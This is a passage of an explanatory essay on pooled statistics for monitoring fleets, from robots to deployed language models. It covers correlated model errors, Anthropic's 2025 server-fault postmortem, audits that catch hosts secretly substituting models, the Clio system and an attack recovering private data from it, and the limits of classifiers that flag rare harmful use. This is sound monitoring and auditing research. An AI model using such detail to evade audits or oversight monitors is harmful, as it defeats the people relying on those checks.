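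The error is in the variance of X². *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* explains that the variance is 4k for independent p-values, but dependence adds twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of terms. Brown's method corrects for this by rescaling the chi-squared distribution. A cancer study, *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data*, needed a version of this correction because its analyses all used the same normal breast data as a control. Robots that compare themselves with one shared reference set have the same problem, even if they work in different countries. Brown's method requires knowing the covariances, which a new shared cause can change.

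E-values, such as the winnings of the monitor that bet on which camera image was newer, can be averaged across units without knowing how the units depend on one another. An e-value has an expected value of at most 1 when nothing has changed. The average of several e-values does too, whatever their dependence, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The average is therefore also an e-value, and an alarm threshold of 100 still limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. In the storm example, if ten robots have the same e-value, their average is that value, so the repetition adds no false evidence.

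Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, proved that when the dependence between e-values is unknown, essentially no other symmetric way of combining them beats the average. P-values have no comparably simple rule. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) calls the set of valid methods for combining dependent p-values very complicated. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), every such method that cannot be improved on works through e-values.

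For independent e-values, the product is also valid and far more powerful. Vovk and Wang simulated 10,000 observations, each shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. The product of the 10,000 e-values is typically about 5 × 10²¹, which is overwhelming evidence of a shift, but their average of about 1.01 provides no evidence. Averaging preserves strong evidence from a few robots but loses weak evidence from many, and combining that weak evidence is the main reason to pool a fleet.

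An operator can recover some power by averaging the robots' e-values each day and multiplying the daily averages. This is valid if each day's average has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier days. Suppose the failure rate of 1,000 robots rises from 2% to 3%, and the alarm threshold is 100. If the robots were independent, the product of all their e-values would reach 100 in about two and a half hours. With standard likelihood ratios, the product of the daily averages takes 45 days, and one robot's record alone takes 104. Calculating the likelihood ratios for a larger rise in the failure rate can speed up detection, and averaging over many robots makes this less risky. If they are calculated for a rise to 6%, the product of the daily averages reaches 100 in about 12 days.

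Averaging e-values across the fleet does not protect against a wrong baseline. The baseline for each robot's e-value has to include ordinary storms. Otherwise, the e-value's expected value will exceed 1 during a stormy week, and so will the expected value of the fleet's average.

### From backup pumps to algorithmic monoculture

Reliability engineers studied shared faults long before anyone deployed fleets of AI systems. Suppose a power plant has two cooling pumps, and each fails 1% of the times the plant needs it. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 occasions. But suppose 10% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance error. Both then fail about 11 times in 10,000, and with a third identical pump, all three would still fail about 10 times in 10,000. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures. The calculation,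 known as the beta-factor model, has been common in nuclear safety since the 1970s.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied the equivalent risk when many organizations use one algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every field has the same variety. Computer security researchers had long used the comparison for networks of identical machines. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can do harm even without a shock, contrary to what the comparison implies.

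In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem holds under two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either must be better on average than the second choice on the same ranking. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its competitor is less accurate.

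Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if they both used human evaluators. This happens because a firm choosing second from a shared ranking has to take the runner-up, while a separate ranking gives it an independent estimate of who is best.

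The theorem does not give the size of the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem also depends on competition for the same candidates, and robots packing separate parcels don't compete in this way. The older comparison with crops and pumps is more useful for a fleet.

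### How often language models make the same mistake

The best measurements of shared failure in AI come from language models, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On the one with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

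These correlations limit what a panel of models can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective sample size of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent.

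Combining models can lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The effective sample size describes the noise in an average, but it can't give the probability that everything fails at once. For example, suppose three units each fail half the time, and every pair is independent. If all three are independent, they fail together one time in eight. If they are linked so that the number of failures is always odd, they fail together one time in four. If the number is always even, they never all fail together. The pairwise correlations are zero in all three cases, so the effective sample size is the same.

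Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Even so, an operator who estimates the risk of a fleet-wide failure from pairs of robots could easily underestimate it.

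### Finding models that fail differently

Buying models from different companies is the obvious remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

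p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing a model with a less correlated one does little to reduce joint errors if the second model makes more errors itself.

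Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict, without labeled answers, which models would fail together. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately. They then removed the part of this gain that response length and the mix of characters could explain. The remainder reflects similarity in how the responses are ordered and structured.

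Pairs that were less alike on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The effect was modest. The average partial correlation was −0.22, and it was about half that with a stronger measure of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. Models that differed more in meaning did not share fewer errors once the new measure was held fixed.

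A more basic limit of training several models on the same data is that they can all fail on a case missing from that data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the data. Retraining with new random choices can make the random errors differ between models, so that they rarely all fail on the same input, but it does not make up for missing examples. If one training example in 1,000 shows a flooded floor, a random set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, and every model trained on that set may fail on flooded floors. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples.

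### Traders with the same false information

Ross and colleagues tested whether correlated models can destabilize a whole system. They first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios, then removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging such models, however many there were, could only cut the variance by about half, from 0.021 to 0.010.

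The link with capability is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The regression used 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs. Treating these pairs as independent is the same mistake as treating 1,000 robots in one storm as independent.

In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share grew. In another test, every model received eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. One model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

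Every trader in the experiment got the same false comments, so the correlation was built in, and the number of traders did not vary. The experiment does show that the same agreement among traders can help or harm, depending on the information they receive. A fleet of robots that relies on one map has a similar weakness, and adding a second model that reads the same map would not remove it.

### How much agreement is too much?

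Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that "excess" agreement is meaningful only relative to a baseline. If some questions are easy and others hard, two independent models will tend to be right and wrong on the same ones. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for the leaderboards Kim and colleagues used, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

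This is not conclusive, because the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, and a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. The paper demonstrates this with 40 random forests, a type of model that averages many decision trees. Their errors seemed uncorrelated when only the forests were analyzed, but adding other types of model revealed that the forests were making the same mistakes.

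Kohli partly avoids this circularity by measuring difficulty from disagreement among people, though questions that are hard for models may not be hard for people. With this measure, at least 66% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy remained on every dataset.

Some measures of correlation are high almost automatically. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. It is therefore more useful to compare the 0.77 with the correlation for human forecasters, which Spiro puts at 0.1 to 0.3, than with zero.

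The right baseline for a fleet operator depends on what it is used for. A bad storm makes the work harder for every robot, so allowing for the weather helps determine whether the software is at fault. But the storm still moves the fleet's average, so an alarm threshold that ignores the weather has to allow for the full correlation between the robots' failures. Customers whose parcels the robots drop also suffer the same harm whatever the explanation.

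Raghavan, who helped to prove the 2021 theorem, also disputes the broader case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are left without one whichever algorithms the firms use. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. They accept that a single algorithm wastes the information in independent opinions, but a shared algorithm that combines several others could use that information, if firms can build one.

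The argument about jobs also weakens one of Kim and colleagues' findings. In their simulation, 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. But if every firm had ranked the applicants perfectly, 75% would have got none, so rejection by every firm is poor evidence of shared error.

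The defense does not fully carry over to robots, because one robot dropping a parcel does not make another robot drop one fewer. The point about finding faults does carry over, and pooled statistics make it stronger. If all 500 robots in the original example rise from a 2% to a 3% failure rate, the operator can detect the change in the fleet average within eight hours, after about 32 extra failures. Suppose the operator instead runs ten different models on 50 robots each, and only one model's failure rate rises by the same amount. Detecting the change in the fleet average then takes 29 days, during which the faulty model causes about 290 extra failures.

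Counting failures separately for each model brings this back to about three days and 32 extra failures, or slightly more after correcting for ten tests. Using ten models instead of one therefore does not reduce the harm that a small, steady decline does before the alarm, and it creates ten chances for something to go wrong. It does help with sudden failures that no alarm could prevent. If a fault stops every robot running a given model at once, a fleet with ten models loses 50 robots instead of 500, unless all ten models share the same weakness.

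## One language model in many deployments, 2024 to 2026

A company that offers a language model to the public runs a fleet of copies with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Unlike robots, the copies have no mechanical parts to wear out, but any flaw in the weights exists in every copy. The copies can still behave differently because they run on different hardware and software and receive different requests.

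The choice of unit is obvious for robots, but for a language model the unit can be a session (one conversation), a customer, a server, or a company that hosts another developer's model. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 100 requests, and 0.8% of all requests go to servers that handle them badly. If these 800 requests are spread randomly across customers, about 55% of customers have at least one. If a customer's requests tend to stay on the same server, the 800 might all come from 40 customers, with 20 each. A monitor that counts affected customers would then show 4% instead of 55%, even though the share of bad requests is the same.

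### Three faults on Claude's servers

The AI company Anthropic had a problem of this kind in August 2025 with its language model, Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three overlapping faults in how its servers ran the model. Customers can use Claude directly or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and the servers use three types of chip.

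From August 5, 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. But about 30% of the people using Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had much worse results than others.

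The other two faults began around August 25 and did not affect the outside platforms. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A code change exposed a compiler bug that could make the model skip the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The bug had stayed hidden until engineers removed an earlier workaround.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. It deployed a routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16 but had not fully reached Bedrock when the postmortem appeared. The stray characters lasted eight days. The compiler bug lasted about nine days on one model and 17 on another.

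The routing fault shows how much the grouping of requests matters. The postmortem gives no failure rates, so assume for illustration that 5% of answers normally fail and 15% of misrouted ones do. The sample-size formula used for the robots then gives the number of answers someone would have to judge to detect the fault.

| Answers the operator judges | Share misrouted | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
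| All Sonnet 4 answers, early August | 0.8% | 1.1 million |
| All Sonnet 4 answers, worst hour | 16% | 2,900 |
| Bedrock only, at its peak | 0.18% | 22 million |
| Vertex AI only | under 0.0004% | over 4 trillion |
| Misrouted requests only | 100% | 91 |

A user whose 20 requests all went to the wrong servers would have had three failures on average instead of one, which is easy to mistake for bad luck. Comparing server types with one another would have required the fewest answers, but someone would still have had to judge those answers. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

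Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could read conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. As a result, the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. This problem is different from the noise that differential privacy adds. Engineers can detect a decline from fleet totals without exposing anyone's conversation, but they usually need to examine a specific failure to find the bug.

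Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the servers that customers use, and promised debugging tools that preserve privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which is a good example of a fleet statistic that is easy to collect. Such characters should almost never appear, so a few cases are enough for an alarm, and a program can count them without anyone reading the conversations.

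### Testing a host from the outside

Customers who cannot inspect a host's servers can still test its answers. Testing matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. A host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with less precision, or by substituting a cheaper one.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. The test statistic is

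distance = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the host's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets).

For example, if two answers from the same source match in 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources match in only 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If the host runs the same model in the same way, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the distance is at least 6.

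The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. A difference did not necessarily mean lower quality, since the measured distance from the original explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed on a set of programming problems. Still, one company's version of Llama was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

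*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a successor that compares a host's answer with many answers from a local copy of the model. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the local ones. The test is designed to use few requests and to work even when hosts try to evade it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to unofficial services that sell access to commercial models. On two benchmarks, answers from one seller's "GPT-5" were statistically different from the official model's. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

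A host can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for 10% of them, the distance in the 2024 test falls to a hundredth of its value for a complete substitution, for the same reason that a fleet average dilutes a change in a few robots. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore scores each answer separately, by how surprising it is to the advertised model:

z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the expected value and variance of that surprisal. An answer from the advertised model should usually have a z near 0, while one from another model often contains tokens that push z above 3.

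Honest hosts complicate this because they choose different settings. They may discourage repetition, add their own instructions, or change the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average about zero, which removes most of the effect these settings have on every answer. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and finds the count that an honest batch exceeds at most 5% of the time under any of them. If none of these configurations discouraged repetition, the developer's own service would fail the audit.

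In tests on 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. The worst result came from an earlier version of the advertised model on the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution of that version and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

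The two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions once their thresholds allowed for the same range of settings an honest host might use. This shows how much an audit's results depend on which settings count as normal, though it doesn't prove the older tests are useless, because *API-TAIL* used adapted versions of them. The 2024 test would flag a host for an undisclosed loss of precision, while *API-TAIL* treats several levels of precision as legitimate.

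### Patterns that no single conversation shows

The tests of hosts use the auditor's own prompts, so they don't measure how people use a model. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study that. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without people reading them.

Clio first uses a language model to summarize each conversation, leaving out private details. It converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the summaries. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions and the size of each group. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations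 cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly.

They also tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations, using a model to judge whether a text could identify a person or small group. It judged that about 10% of the original conversations could, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model was right on 98% of a deliberately difficult test set, so its errors could account for much of the 1.5%. The result for the group descriptions is more reassuring because nearly all of them got the best possible score.

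Clio also found misuse that was invisible in individual conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the system, reports that in September 2024 a network of automated accounts was generating spam for search engines. Each conversation was an acceptable request for keywords, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to produce sexual role-play. Clio led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude, too. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it could catch requests that a search for identical text would have missed.

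Anthropic found these networks by turning off some of the privacy protections. Its safety investigations do not use the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorized employees can trace the results to individual accounts. An operator who has to find a faulty robot faces the same conflict between protecting privacy and tracing a fault to its source. Large networks remain a problem, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy Claude's abilities into other models, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. Limiting each account does little to stop someone who can open more, so monitoring the whole network is more useful.

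### Clio's successors

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) also used Clio to study ordinary use, by matching conversations with occupational tasks. For many questions, analyzing Clio's groups of conversations gave similar results to analyzing each conversation. This suggests that an operator who wants only the broad share of conversations about each kind of task loses little by seeing only groups.

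Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, the company let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with it (Anthropic, 2026). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only group descriptions and counts.

Researchers write the questions that Claude answers for every conversation, and the pilot showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category. Nobody reads the conversations, so these errors are hard to catch. The researchers tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations in which casual and creative use is more common than in Claude's traffic. Because of this distribution shift, some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

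Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that a question can lead Claude to report problems that don't exist. If the question is what went wrong in each conversation, and Claude has no way to answer "nothing," it will name a fault in every one. An operator who used such a question to monitor harm would start with a baseline rate that is too high.

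Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified none, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

The protections can fail against an attacker who adds conversations to the data. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed this on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. They recovered the hidden medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers the attack impractical on the real system, because outsiders don't know which week researchers will sample or what they will ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving more researchers access increases the number of people who know.

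Random sampling also protects users. If a provider handles 100 million conversations a day and samples 250,000 from one week, a given conversation has a 1 in 2,800 chance of being in the study. Sampling makes an attack harder but does not limit what a successful one can reveal. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with a formal guarantee of differential privacy, which does set such a limit but also restricts what the output can show about very rare conversations.

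### From one to two in a million

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors. If it dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the figure Annamalai and colleagues give as an example, it could not show a separate group for any behavior that appears in fewer than 50 of 250,000 sampled conversations, or 200 per million. Raising the minimum would protect privacy better but hide more behaviors.

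An operator that knows what to look for can count the behavior directly, but if the behavior is rare, the count will be small and changes in the rate will be hard to detect. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations analyzed, or about five at most, contained requests that broke the company's election policies. With five cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. Detecting a doubling of the rate would take about 880,000 conversations, or three and a half samples of this size.

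Some harmful behaviors are much rarer. If the rate of such a behavior doubles from one to two per million conversations, detecting the change takes 17.5 million conversations by the same formula. That sample would contain about 18 cases at the old rate and 35 at the new one. A provider with 100 million conversations a day would collect it in about four hours, while a customer with 10,000 a day would need nearly five years.

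This assumes a perfect classifier. If the classifier catches every harmful conversation but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the provider gets about 100,000 false flags a day, with a standard deviation of 316 from chance alone. The doubling adds only 100 flags a day, so the provider needs about 147 days to detect it.

The false-flag rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, programming questions about security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. If more people look for jobs in January, false flags rise even though harmful use has not changed. This is a mix shift in topics instead of robots. If the false-flag rate varies by 1% of its value from day to day, the daily number of flags varies by another 1,000, and detection takes more than four years.

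| Conversations a day | Perfect classifier | 0.1% false flags | False-flag rate also varies by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4 hours | 147 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 million | 18 days | 40 years | 44 years |
| 10,000 | 4.8 years | 4,000 years | 4,000 years |

The daily variation hurts the largest provider most, because chance has the least effect there. Even an unlimited number of conversations would only reduce the 4.4 years to about four.

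A better remedy is to check the flagged conversations again. If a second check keeps every harmful conversation and wrongly confirms only one false flag in 1,000, about 100 false flags a day remain, and detection takes about eight hours. The provider runs this check on only 100,000 conversations a day instead of 100 million. A second check that uses a similar model may repeat the first one's mistakes. If it wrongly confirms 10% of the false flags, detection takes about 15 days, or 30 if the remaining flags still vary by 1%. The provider could also compare each topic with its own past, so that a busy month for résumés does not look like an increase in harm.

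### Which results from robots still apply

The argument for pooling is even stronger for customers and individual conversations than for robots, because the behaviors of interest can be far rarer than a dropped parcel. But the provider can have 100 million conversations and still lack evidence, because it has reliable judgments on only a few of them.

Whether the copies' results are independent depends mainly on the inputs. Copies with identical weights tend to succeed or fail together on the same prompt. If an auditor sends the same ten prompts to each of 1,000 copies, and any two copies' results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 answers have an effective sample size of only about 20. With 10,000 different, unrelated prompts, it would be 10,000, even though every copy is the same. The provider therefore needs varied inputs, which its users already supply.

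Real traffic is less varied than the number of conversations suggests. A customer's app may attach the same instructions to a million requests, and a trick for getting around a model's safeguards can spread to thousands of users in a day. If one app causes most of the new cases, it is safer to treat each customer as one unit and measure the variation between customers.

Identical inputs help answer a different question, whether two servers run the model in the same way. If both get the same prompts, differences in difficulty cancel out, just as the effects of storms do when an operator compares robots with a control group. This is why Model Equality Testing asks for several answers to each prompt. The answers still vary by chance, especially when the model works as an agent that takes many steps and uses tools. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*,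 Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) found that some repeat runs of an agent's task used about five times as much input text as the original. A single repeat could therefore suggest a fault when nothing has changed.

A stable reference period is harder to find for a language model than for a robot in one warehouse, because the developer releases new models, users bring new tasks, and the monitor changes too. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest versions of Claude. If a new version is better at recognizing harmful conversations, the measured rate rises on the day of the switch even if the conversations haven't changed. To separate changes in the monitor from changes in the conversations, the provider can run the old and new monitors on the same conversations for a while. It can also test each new model on a fixed set of prompts, but this only helps if the set includes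 the kind of problem that appears. Anthropic's evaluations in August 2025 did not.

The methods that detect when a set fraction of a fleet has declined also assume that the operator knows each unit's original accuracy. Most conversations have no agreed right answer, so nobody knows the original accuracy on them. A small error in the baseline can be larger than the change the operator is trying to detect. In the example above, if the true false-flag rate is 0.101% and the provider believes it is 0.1%, the provider gets about 1,000 unexplained flags a day, ten times as many as the doubling adds.

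Those methods wait for a set fraction because updating a whole fleet is expensive, but that reason often does not apply here. Anthropic could undo a faulty change on its servers without visiting customers or taking their devices out of service, so it made sense to act even if only 0.8% of requests were affected. The routing fix still took 12 days to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms. Changing behavior that comes from the weights can take longer because it may require new training, followed by tests of the new model.

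### Conversations the provider never sees

The provider's detection times all assume that it can examine every conversation, but some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their data. Tamkin and colleagues excluded some of these customers even from safety investigations, and their published results omit all business customers.

If a provider can examine 80% of its conversations and a harmful behavior is equally common in the rest, the four hours in the example become a little over five. If the behavior occurs only in the other 20%, the provider will never detect it from its own data. Businesses use models for different tasks and connect them to different tools, so a provider cannot safely assume the unseen conversations resemble the others.

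Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a compromise that stores the data needed to detect misuse in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic gives stolen customer credentials as an example of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. It planned to introduce the system in phases from fall 2026, with zero retention for eligible customers until then.

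Detecting rare behavior depends more on whether anyone can combine the counts than on where the data are stored. A customer with 10,000 conversations a day would need nearly five years on its own, even with a perfect classifier. A thousand such customers who pooled their counts by secure aggregation would need less than two days.

The developer of an open-weight model has even less information, because anyone can run a copy without reporting to the developer. Gretz and colleagues describe companies moving agents from commercial services to open-weight models on their own servers, for reasons including cost and control over their data. Each company can then learn only from its own traffic, and it may not be able to use all of that, because recording the full content of real requests generally requires users' explicit consent. Outsiders can send test prompts to a public host to check whether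 it runs the right weights, but they cannot do this with a private deployment.
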